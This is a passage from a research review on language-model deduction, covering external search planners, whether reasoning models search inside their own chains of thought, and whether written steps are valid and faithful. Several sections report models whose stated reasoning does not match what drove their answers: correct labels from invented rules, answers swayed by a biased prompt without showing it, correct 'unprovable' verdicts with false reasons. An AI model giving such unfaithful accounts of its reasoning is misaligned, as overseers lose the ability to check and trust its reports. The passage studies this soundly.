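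LEAP's extra compute is harder to justify. Its small lead over chain of thought on five-hop PrOntoQA could be due to chance, and the system may have needed hundreds of calls per problem to get it. Zhao and colleagues didn't test self-consistency. It might not have matched LEAP, since it barely helped InstructGPT in Saparov and He's tests, but Zhao and colleagues used a different model, GPT-3.5. They could also have used the same number of calls in other ways, such as generating many complete proofs and having a verifier choose among them.

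Newer deduction tests still allow each method a different number of model calls. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* compares a vote over 10 reasoning chains with two search methods, RAP and Tree of Thoughts, on ProofWriter and another set of deduction problems. The vote takes 10 or 11 calls, and the searches take more because they expand several branches at each step.

The published figures can't be used to compare the methods at equal budgets. Wei and colleagues tried to compare tree-search methods on mathematics and concluded that a fair ranking would require rerunning every method, because the original papers use different budgets and leave out the compute used by their verifiers. For deduction, the new runs would also need harder problems than five-hop PrOntoQA, where the strongest models now get every answer right with a single chain of thought.

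## Do reasoning models already search inside their own chain?

An external planner like LEAP is of little use if a reasoning model already does the same search in its own chain of thought. Training may have taught models to do this, since reinforcement learning rewards right answers however the models reach them, and their chains contain many second attempts. But a chain that looks like a search isn't enough to show that an external planner is redundant. The model must also be able to learn to search, its search must affect its answer, and an additional external search must add little or nothing.

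### Writing a search as text

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, showed that a transformer can learn to search from written examples. They used Countdown, a relative of the Game of 24 in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target between 10 and 100. Ordinary programs searched for solutions to 500,000 such problems using 12 strategies, and the researchers wrote out each search as one string of text, dead ends included. For the wumpus problem, such a string might read:

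"Goal: bright. Start at wumpus. Try tumpus, then yumpus. No rule left. Back to wumpus. Try rompus, then lempus, then bright. Goal reached."

The text includes the goal, the current position, each choice of what to explore and each step back. It omits the programs' estimates of how promising a position is, so the model has to form its own.

One model with 250 million parameters was trained on these strings, and another of the same size was trained only on the best solutions. The search-trained model solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the other, even though it had seen fewer correct answers because the programs' searches succeeded only about 57% of the time. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search-trained models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the programs could solve.

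Saparov and He found that putting a few worked examples of backtracking in the prompt did not help InstructGPT. Training on hundreds of thousands of searches evidently helps much more than showing a few examples.

### One long search or many short attempts

A model that can backtrack may still use its computation inefficiently. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of small model and gave them equal amounts of computation. One learned from complete depth-first searches and searched in a single long chain. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts at each problem. The problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The independent attempts solved more Countdown problems, but the single long search solved more hard Sudoku puzzles.

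Part of the reason was the quality of the searches in the training data. The depth-first program solved only 57% of the Countdown problems, and the model learned to search the same way, so making the model larger didn't help. The program solved 98% of the Sudoku problems, and Sudoku also has a much deeper search tree, which favours backtracking.

The Countdown searches were also wordy. When Qin and colleagues cut one intermediate step from the written searches, the backtracking model had to do that step without writing it out, and it became about as accurate as the independent attempts.

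Reinforcement learning then raised the backtracking model to nearly 70% on Countdown, well above the program it had learned from, and its search followed the program's less closely. The other model became much better on its first attempt, but its attempts grew so similar that extra ones added little. The backtracking model's improvement is good evidence that training can produce a better search than the hand-written one the model first learned to copy. Both models, though, had only 17 million parameters and were trained only on Countdown.

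The scoring also favoured independent attempts because it didn't account for the need to pick out the right one. In Countdown, simple arithmetic can do that. In deduction, if ten chains end with "Max is bright" and ten with "Max is not bright", the answers alone don't show which is correct. The Countdown result is therefore weak evidence against backtracking in deduction.

Writing the whole search as a single string may be part of the problem, because the model writes each new step with all the earlier dead ends still in its input. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to list several next steps together and mark each as viable, a dead end or the goal. A program then continues each viable branch separately, without the text of unrelated branches. This model solved every Game of 24 problem in the test. A version trained to write the whole search as one string solved 47%, and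 Tree of Thoughts solved 32% even with 100 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning without examples of search reached only 15%, which suggests it works better on a model that has already learned to backtrack.

PrOntoQA was too easy to separate the methods. All of them scored between 97.5% and 100%, even the one trained only on correct proofs.

### Choosing a branch without writing it out

Writing out every branch is practical only when there are few. When there are many, the model has to pick a promising step before writing anything about it, so it must do some of the lookahead while computing a single token.

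Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether small transformers can learn to search. They gave each model a network of points joined by arrows, a start and a goal, and asked only for the next point on a path to the goal. In one version, the arrows were sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

How far ahead a model could search depended heavily on its training data. Simple random networks rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look further. A six-layer model trained on an even spread of distances was almost perfect up to 20 steps, the most its input could hold. When the training problems stopped at 12 steps, the model could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

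Saparov and colleagues then altered parts of the models' internal calculations to find out how they searched. For each point in the network, the model stores the set of points it can reach, and each layer merges some of these sets. On the wumpus problem, one layer might record that "wumpus" leads to "rompus" and "rompus" leads to "lempus", and the next would combine these to record that "wumpus" leads to "lempus". The distance covered can double with each layer.

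As the graphs the models had to search grew, fewer of the 14 training runs at each graph size succeeded, and larger models didn't learn the task more reliably. Letting the models write intermediate steps, either as a depth-first search or in the style of selection-inference, made the task easier, but they still struggled with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not learn robust search from standard training.

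That prediction rests on very small models trained from scratch, and the researchers acknowledged that much larger models or a different order of training might succeed. A theoretical paper, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026), also suggests that the architecture isn't the obstacle. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers are enough for a transformer to carry out a written depth-first search efficiently. With k layers, where k is at least three, it can also look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead when choosing a branch, which is five steps with five layers and 129 with ten. They also proved that a two-layer model can learn depth-first search from suitably chosen examples, under an idealised form of training, and then apply it to graphs it has never seen.

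A large model therefore has more than enough layers for the forks in PrOntoQA. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model has learned in training to use them this way.

### Search trees from 9,696 chains

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models wander through possible solutions instead of exploring them systematically. They found invalid steps, repeated exploration and conclusions that the reasoning didn't support. Even when a model returns to an earlier step, it may only be checking its work, not searching. *ReJump* (2025), a method for turning a chain of thought into a tree, records these checks separately from returns that start a new branch.

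Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, measured how far models search and whether they use what they find. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other on a board of four rows and nine columns, where a piece can go in any empty square. They had complete chains of thought for 14 of the models, 9,696 in total. GPT-5 turned each chain into a tree of the moves the player considered. On a sample of 140 chains, GPT-5 and a human reader agreed on the tree's maximum depth 98.6% of the time.

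Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Since the model was the same, the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement.

The searches were shallow, however. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, counting each player's moves separately, while earlier research estimated four to six for human players. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human estimate comes from a model fitted to people's choices rather than from anything they wrote. Among the language models, considering more first moves was associated with winning more, but searching deeper made no detectable difference once Chen and colleagues had accounted for the number of first moves considered.

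They also tried to predict each choice from its tree. One method scored the positions at the ends of the branches and worked backward, assuming that each player picks the best move available. A "myopic" method scored only the position right after each candidate first move. The myopic method predicted the choices better for every model they could analyse. On turns where only one of the two methods was right, the myopic method was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

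The chains might still have affected the choices in ways these predictions did not capture. To test this, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the chains of three models, had each model choose again based on the remaining text, and counted how often the move changed.

| Text deleted | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
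| The same, but with paragraphs about the move itself put back | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about later moves put back too | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The discussion of the chosen move clearly mattered, but the part that looked further ahead hardly did. This test has a gap, though, because a paragraph about the first move could contain a verdict, such as "this wins", that the model reached by looking ahead. Deleting the later moves would then change little, even if they had produced the verdict. The prediction results don't depend on deleting text, so they are better evidence that the models ignored their deeper searches.

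### From a board game to a proof

A player can judge a position in four-in-a-row fairly well by counting threats on the board. A PrOntoQA statement such as "Max is a tumpus" has nothing similar to count, so a model that ignored everything deeper could only guess which branch to take at the first fork. DeepSeek-R1, a version of which played in the tournament, gets every five-hop PrOntoQA problem right with an ordinary chain of thought, so it can't be ignoring what it finds further along a branch in these problems.

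The difference may arise because the game requires the model to use a line of imagined moves to judge the first one, allowing for an opponent who will choose the most damaging reply. In a deduction, the branch that reaches the goal is the proof, so the model can write both branches and keep the one that works. Chen and colleagues also suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model often predicts them wrongly. This reason applies less to short proofs, where each step follows from a stated rule.

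The game is more informative about deductions that are too large to write out. In those, a model has to abandon some branches after exploring only part of them, and it could write several steps of lookahead that don't affect its choice. But Chen and colleagues tested only one game, and their 14 models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Adding a search from outside

Some researchers still build planners for reasoning models. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) starts from the view that these models usually go straight from one step to the next without comparing directions. Its program pauses the model between steps, simulates several ways to continue, and scores each on its chance of success and the computation it would need, much as LEAP does.

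In *HyPER*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether tree search helps a reasoning model. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition and gave each method a similar amount of computation. REBASE, ETS and Monte Carlo tree search all branch between reasoning steps, and ETS also uses a trained verifier.

| Method | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
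| Self-consistency | 25 | 83.3% |
| REBASE, 8 branches | 24 | 80.0% |
| REBASE, 16 branches | 25 | 83.3% |
| ETS | 22 | 73.3% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 22 | 73.3% |

Qiu and colleagues think that reasoning models have learned to produce coherent chains and that a tree imposed from outside disrupts them. The scores fit this explanation but can't establish it. REBASE with eight branches solved one fewer problem than self-consistency, and the two worst methods solved three fewer. Self-consistency averaged 88.0% in the main experiments with the same model and problems, so its score varied by more than its one-problem lead over REBASE. A poor verifier could also make tree search fail, even if the model wasn't already searching well by itself.

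HyPER, Qiu and colleagues' system, also controls the model from outside, but it runs many chains at once. It drops chains in which the model's next-word predictions seem uncertain, and branches when the remaining chains become too similar. The final vote gives more weight to long, confident chains. On the same 30 problems, HyPER averaged 94.0% accuracy and used about half as many tokens as self-consistency.

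Much of the benefit can come from the voting rule. On the 2025 competition, HyPER scored 96.7% with its own rule but 86.7% with a plain majority vote, the same as self-consistency. So outside help can still improve a reasoning model's answers, but choosing well among finished chains may matter more than searching within them.

### A case where outside search won

Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, report that outside search succeeded with older models. Abductive reasoning here means finding the unstated premises that would settle a question. In one of their test sets, based on FOLIO, people changed words so that a problem might mention a professor in one sentence and a teacher in another. A logic solver can't connect the two without the premise that professors are teachers.

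Their system, PACS, has a language model propose such premises one at a time and translate each into logic. After each one, a solver checks whether the question now has an answer. If it doesn't, the program counts the combinations of true and false still possible for the statements in the problem. It continues from the partial solutions that leave the fewest possibilities and the fewest undecided statements, then takes a vote among the paths that reached an answer. QUAIL, the second test set below, consists of reading-comprehension questions.

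| Model and method | FOLIO, altered | QUAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, self-consistency | 71% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B, PACS | 82% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, self-consistency | 77% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, PACS | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, self-consistency | 82% | 80% |

GPT-OSS-120B is the only reasoning model of the three. With PACS, the larger Llama model beat it and the much smaller one tied with it. Cotnareanu and colleagues take this as a sign that a well-designed search can produce good reasoning more efficiently than further training.

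The comparison doesn't separate the effect of search from that of the solver, because GPT-OSS-120B had neither. A beam search without a solver raised Llama 3.3 70B to only 78% on the altered FOLIO problems, though it reached 82% on QUAIL. The solver's count probably explains much of the advantage, because it measures progress exactly, while other planners rely on a model's estimate. Cotnareanu and colleagues didn't run PACS on a reasoning model. They say that such models tend to sketch the whole solution at the start, which makes it difficult to add a search over single steps.

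GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. The task also differs from deduction over a stated theory, which contains every premise the proof needs. PACS has to find premises that nobody has written down, so a model has no list of rules to work through in its chain.

### Evidence from 2026 on deduction

Models made rapid progress on hard Sudokus in 2026 without a separate planner, which is probably the best evidence that they now search inside their own chain of thought. The failures on ProLong are weak evidence against this, because those proofs contained no forks where a model would have to choose between paths.

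*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* notes that closed models provide only a summary of their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues excluded 13 of their 27 models for the same reason. Outside researchers therefore can't extract search trees from the leading commercial models as they can from open ones.

Formal security proofs for cryptographic systems provide some evidence about harder deductions. In *ShannonProver* (2026), a language-model agent writes such proofs and a program checks each step. As with the tumpus branch, a step can pass the check without bringing the agent closer to a proof. For example, the agent may choose an invariant (a property that must stay true throughout a procedure) that is too weak to finish the proof. The agent backtracked at least once in 38% of the successful proofs that needed an invariant, and in 43% of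 the successful proofs that linked one version of a security problem to another.

One line of work with backtracking was enough for routine steps but not for these two harder kinds of proof. Some branches stalled or failed completely, so the system became more reliable when it started further branches from saved points in the proof.

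## Do explicit steps make the reasoning checkable?

People want written steps partly so that they can check them. Three separate properties determine what a check can establish. Each step should follow from the theory and earlier conclusions, the steps together should prove the answer, and they should be what actually led the model to it. The table shows four ways a model might correctly answer "true" when asked whether Max is bright.

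| Written chain | How the model reached "true" | Steps valid? | Answer proved? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wumpus, so rompus, so lempus, so bright | By these steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wumpus, so rompus, so lempus, so bright | By noticing that the goal has no "not" in it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wumpus, so tumpus, so yumpus | By guessing at the dead end | Yes | No | No |
| Wumpus, so tumpus, so lempus, so bright | By these steps | No | No | Yes |

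A careful reader can find the faults in the last two chains by comparing them with the theory, but cannot tell the top two apart because their text is identical.

Creswell and Shanahan define a reasoning step as a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of selected statements and i is the conclusion. A trace, or written record of steps, is connected if every selected statement is either in the theory or an earlier conclusion, and valid if, in addition, every i follows from its s. The chain that stops at "yumpus" is valid by this definition, so a checker also has to test whether the last conclusion settles the goal.

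They call a system faithful if its computations mirror logical validity. Later work, including *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), mostly uses the word in the table's sense.

### Right labels from wrong proofs

Kazemi and colleagues checked 50 reasoning chains in which PaLM 540B had reached the correct label on ProofWriter, and only 28% were correct proofs. With a sample this small, the true share is probably between 17% and 42%. Most of LAMBADA's proofs passed the same check.

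Invented facts and rules were the most common fault. In one problem, the bear sees the mouse, anyone who sees the mouse chases the bear, and anyone who chases the bear sees the squirrel. The bear therefore chases itself, and so it sees the squirrel. The model reached the same conclusion, but it did so by writing that the bear chases the mouse and making up a rule that anyone who chases the mouse sees the squirrel.

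Other chains ignored one of a rule's conditions. In one, Charlie was young and green, and the theory included the rule that young, green things are nice, which would have settled the question in one step. The model instead used a rule about things that are nice and green, although it hadn't established that Charlie was nice. Some conclusions were unrelated to the step before them. In one case, the model worked out that Erin was quiet and gave this as its reason for rejecting "Erin is not nice", although the theory stated that she was nice.

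These chains were bad proofs, but they were checkable, and the researchers could find the mistakes because the steps were written out. The audit gives a strong reason not to trust a chain just because its answer is right, but it doesn't show that writing the chain was useless.

PaLM is long obsolete, but *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar problem in models trained to write out solutions to generated grade-school maths problems. On problems like those in training, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace. As problems got deeper, correct answers more often came with invalid traces.

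| Operations in the problem | Correct answer and valid trace (share of all problems) | Invalid trace (share of correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 39.7% | 31.6% |

These figures imply that the model still answered about 58% of the deepest problems correctly, but that almost a third of those answers relied on an invalid derivation. Training for twice as long made no difference.

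### What separate calls guarantee

In selection-inference, the inference call isn't given the question, so the answer has to be derived from the selected facts. Creswell and colleagues call the resulting steps a causal trace, to distinguish them from an explanation that a model produces with or after its answer.

In their example, a theory mentions a white lion and a green lion, and the question is what colour Greg the lion is. The trace shows which lion the model generalised from, so the reader can decide whether to trust the answer. If a conclusion is wrong, the reader can replace it and rerun the later steps.

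Creswell and colleagues also compared fine-tuned selection-inference with a model fine-tuned to write the whole proof in one pass. They measured how closely each model's proofs matched the reference proofs. The score was the number of steps the two proofs shared, divided by the total number of distinct steps across both. If the reference proof has three steps and the model writes those three and two others, the score is 3/5. Selection-inference scored significantly higher. The one-pass model found most of the right steps, but it often put them in the wrong order, repeated some and added detours. The measure ignores order, so the ordering mistakes did not lower the one-pass model's score.

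In a more direct test, Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts from ProofWriter problems and kept the rules, to see how three systems would answer when no valid proof was possible. One of the systems was EntailmentWriter, an earlier proof-writing model that they extended to give an answer.

| System | Full theory | Rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference with a halter | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Proof and answer in one pass | 65.4% | 61.2% |
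| EntailmentWriter with an answer | 53.5% | 53.4% |

The one-pass model lost only about four points, so its written proofs can't have contributed much to its answers. EntailmentWriter's result is less informative, because the model was close to guessing even with the full theory.

Selection-inference depended far more on the facts, but it still scored 29.5%. It returned "Unknown" on 69.7% of the problems and gave an answer on the other 30.3%. If the 29.5% and 69.7% figures cover the same problems, nearly all of those answers were right, although nothing in the theory could prove them. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so some clue to the answer must have reached the model.

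The selection call is the most likely route, because it receives the question. It could pick a rule whose conclusion matches the goal, and the inference call, given that rule but no fact to apply it to, might simply output the rule's conclusion. Creswell and Shanahan's figures suggest that separate modules can sometimes exploit accidental clues of this kind, although Kazemi and colleagues maintain that they can't. The halter is another possible route, since it also receives the question when it determines whether a conclusion is enough to answer it.

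The separation also doesn't make the steps valid. Once a false conclusion enters the theory, later steps can build on it, and the trace then faithfully records a bad argument. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that even their value function can't guarantee every step is correct.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had an early version of Claude break general knowledge questions into subquestions and answer them using two methods. In one, the model answered all the subquestions in a single output. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate call that didn't include the original question, then combined the answers in a final call.

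| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one output | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher means more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after mistakes were inserted | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

A user's suggestion of a wrong answer in the prompt can sway the model without appearing in its reasoning. Writing subquestions made the answer depend more on the written reasoning but did not protect against this influence. Answering the subquestions in separate calls was the only method that did, and it lowered accuracy by about four points. The experiment is old and didn't involve deduction, but it isolates the effect of restricting each call's input better than the logic experiments do.

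### Do roll-outs explain LEAP's choices?

Zhao and colleagues claim that roll-outs make LEAP's choices easier to interpret, but they didn't test whether the roll-outs helped anyone understand or check a proof.

For the GPT-3.5 version, the claim is partly true by construction, because the roll-outs alone determine which candidate step is chosen. A written chain of thought gives a weaker guarantee, since models playing four-in-a-row often wrote out later moves that had little effect on their choice. The claim is weaker for the T5 version, where the choice also depends on the models' own preferences.

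However, a roll-out doesn't show why GPT-3.5 proposed those candidates and not others, and the verifier gives a number without a reason. The roll-outs also don't cover the final verdict on PrOntoQA. GPT-3.5 gives that verdict with both the finished proof and the goal in its prompt, so it could fill in a missing step itself or accept a proof that doesn't hold.

A roll-out can also contain false conclusions. If the program picks a step because a false simulated conclusion misled the verifier, the roll-out still accurately shows why the program picked that step, so a reader might spot the mistake.

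But LEAP can simulate far too many steps to read, up to 125 in one round and 2,500 over the maximum of 20 rounds at its usual settings. A reader would have to settle for comparing the winning roll-out with its closest rival at a step where the choice looked doubtful.

The length of a search matters less if the system can extract a short proof from it. Kazemi and colleagues describe a search in which LAMBADA tests whether Dave is green. The program tried one rule, went in a circle, tried another and hit its depth limit before it found a proof. The finished proof uses only four rules, and anyone can check it without looking at the failed attempts. Dave is white and young, so he is kind. He is kind and young, so he is cold. He is cold, so he is blue, and because he is blue and cold, he is green.

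An answer of "Unknown" is different because the evidence for it is the program's dead ends. To check it by hand, a reader would have to confirm that the program tried every relevant rule and that each failure was genuine.

### "Unprovable" for the wrong reason

ProLong makes negative answers much easier to check, because a single missing fact blocks the proof. A model that answers "unprovable" can fully justify the answer by naming the missing fact.

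*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* examines how often models did so at depth 22. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, and its stated reasons were as follows:

- In 34 cases, it named the fact that was really missing.
- In 21, it blamed something else that the program did in fact support.
- In 15, it gave a vague or incomplete argument.
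- In 14, it gave only the answer.

So a quarter of its correct answers came with a false reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse, naming the missing fact in 11% of its 91 correct "unprovable" answers.

The GPT-5.5 figures are less certain than the DeepSeek ones. OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning, so some of the 29 vague or empty explanations may have left out a correct reason. Excluding those 29, the model named the right fact in 34 of 55 cases. GPT-5.5 also classified the explanations, and the researchers checked only a sample of its judgements by hand.

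Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe these traces as unfaithful, but they measured whether the stated reason was correct, and a model can base its answer on an incorrect reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected nearly all the provable queries on similar grounds, so the same mistake may well have produced most of its correct rejections. If so, those traces were faithful but invalid, like the last chain about Max.

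### Testing whether the steps matter

Researchers who want to know whether a model uses its written steps have to change something and see whether the answer changes, or catch the model in a contradiction. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* takes the second approach, using ordinary questions without planted hints. A model might argue that Ann is taller than Max when asked one way, and that Max is taller than Ann when the question is reversed. Each argument can look reasonable on its own, but something other than the argument probably determines the answer. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less than other models but weren't entirely faithful.

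*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study tested only hints about which answer the user favoured. Neither result is much evidence about deduction from a stated theory, where the answer depends more on the steps.

A closer match comes from Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, who gave two small Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented names. Each fact had the form "The r of X is Y", and the question required the model to follow a chain of two to six of them, stating each result on the way. They then tested each stated result in two ways:

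1. They replaced the result with a different name in the text, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.
2. They left the text alone and changed the model's internal activations at that point, substituting those from a run in which the step had a different result. This technique is called activation patching.

In both tests, a step counted as used only if the model gave the new answer that the substituted result implied, because a change to some other answer might just mean that the interference had confused the model.

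| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Patched activations | 76.9% | 54.8% |

For the larger model, patching an unrelated position produced the new answer 11.3% of the time. Patching the original fact in the prompt did so 83% of the time, which is about the most the method could achieve. So most of the steps the model wrote did feed into its answer, and this held from two hops to six. For the smaller model, the share fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six. That drop is based on fairly few problems, because the model produced a correct, properly formatted solution for only 120 of 250.

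Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's conclusion that editing the text overstates faithfulness may be too strong. Patching changes one layer at one place and leaves the original name in the text, where the model can still read it, so its lower figure could underestimate faithfulness.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) found that some larger models' answers depended much less on their written steps. It tested 12 models on tasks where the intermediate steps completely determine the answer. In one task, the model traces a short Python function, writing down the value of each variable, and then states the output. The researchers changed a value in the trace and asked for the output again. Qwen3-235B's output agreed with its original trace 74% of the time, but with both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. The gap between these two rates averaged around 20 percentage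 points on three of the four test sets.

A model that can run the function for itself has good reason to ignore a planted error. But the models were even less likely to follow the steps when the researchers replaced a wrong set with a correct one. This casts doubt on whether a person can repair an answer by correcting the step that went wrong. The problem largely disappeared when an outside tool calculated the final answer from the steps, much as LAMBADA's program does.

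On the lookup problems, the larger model relied more on its steps, while the largest model in the Python test relied on them very little. One explanation is that models use written steps when they need them. A model with 4 billion parameters probably can't follow six invented facts without writing them down, but one with 235 billion may be able to work out a short function's result without written steps. If so, the strongest models may write short PrOntoQA proofs that have little influence on their answers. But the Qwen3 models in the Python test had their reasoning mode switched off, and none of these studies tested a leading model of late 2026.

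Traces can even be useful in training when their content is wrong. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes models that learned to solve mazes from examples with search traces. Accuracy fell when irrelevant traces replaced the correct ones in some examples, but was high again when every trace was irrelevant. Further reinforcement learning then made the solutions more accurate, yet very few of the traces were valid, so rewarding the final answer evidently doesn't train a model to write valid steps.

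Researchers could establish this because the traces had a fixed format. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes a checker for traces of A*, a standard search algorithm. The checker replays each operation and rejects a trace that, for example, moves into a wall or ends with a different route from the one the search found. According to the paper, this kind of check is practically impossible for DeepSeek-R1, whose chains of thought are in ordinary language and can often be interpreted in several ways.

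### Checking steps automatically

Another model can check each step when the steps are written in ordinary language. Creswell and Shanahan's value function isn't suitable for this, because it also penalises valid steps that lead away from the goal. A checker needs to accept those steps and reject a proof only if a step is invalid or the proof never reaches the goal.

General models can also act as checkers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often reject their own faulty steps when shown them in isolation, so checking each step in a fresh call should catch some errors. But a checker that wrongly rejects just 1% of valid steps will reject at least one step in 63% of correct 100-step proofs, if its mistakes are independent. And if it accepts an invalid step, the error may go undetected through the rest of the process.

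Once each step is translated into logic, a theorem prover can check it exactly, as in the work of Zheng, Li and colleagues, but the check is only as reliable as the translation. *Lie to Me* also points out that this approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, which often can't be translated in a workable way.

The model can instead write its proof in a formal language from the start. Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed a very simple one for their tests, with a checker that ignores minor notation errors and reports the first real error. On one proof-writing task in basic propositional logic, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 only 35%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22%. These models are now well behind the best, but the scores show how much harder it can be to write a full proof than to give a true-or-false answer.

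Lean is a more powerful language of this kind, widely used for mathematics. A user, or a model, states definitions, assumptions and a theorem, then supplies a proof. A small program called the kernel checks every inference. For the wumpus problem, suppose the six sentences have the names h1 to h6, in the order of the original list. A complete proof that Max is bright is then:

`h6 max (h5 max (h3 max h1))`

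The kernel reads this from the inside out. Applying h3, "Every wumpus is a rompus", to h1, "Max is a wumpus", gives "Max is a rompus". Applying h5 then gives "Max is a lempus", and h6 gives "Max is bright". If the model wrote h2 instead of h3, the innermost part would prove that Max is a tumpus, and the kernel would reject the proof at h5, which requires a rompus.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the goal follows from the assumptions, regardless of which model wrote the proof, how long the search took or whether the model had guessed the answer beforehand. The second chain about Max is unfaithful, but it is as good as the first for showing that the goal follows. Faithfulness matters when nobody can check the steps exactly, or when someone wants to use them to predict how the model will behave on other problems.

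A machine-checked proof doesn't establish that the formulas match the English or that the premises are true. If the translation is wrong, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. A person still has to compare the theory and the goal with their formal versions, but this is much less work than checking a long proof, because Lean checks the steps in between.

Failing to find a proof doesn't by itself show that none exists, so an answer of "Unknown" needs different evidence. For "Is Max loud?", a model could describe two situations in which all six sentences are true. In both, Max is a wumpus, a tumpus, a rompus, a yumpus, a lempus and bright, but he is loud in only one. A program can immediately check both descriptions against the theory, and together they prove that the theory implies neither that Max is loud nor that he isn't.
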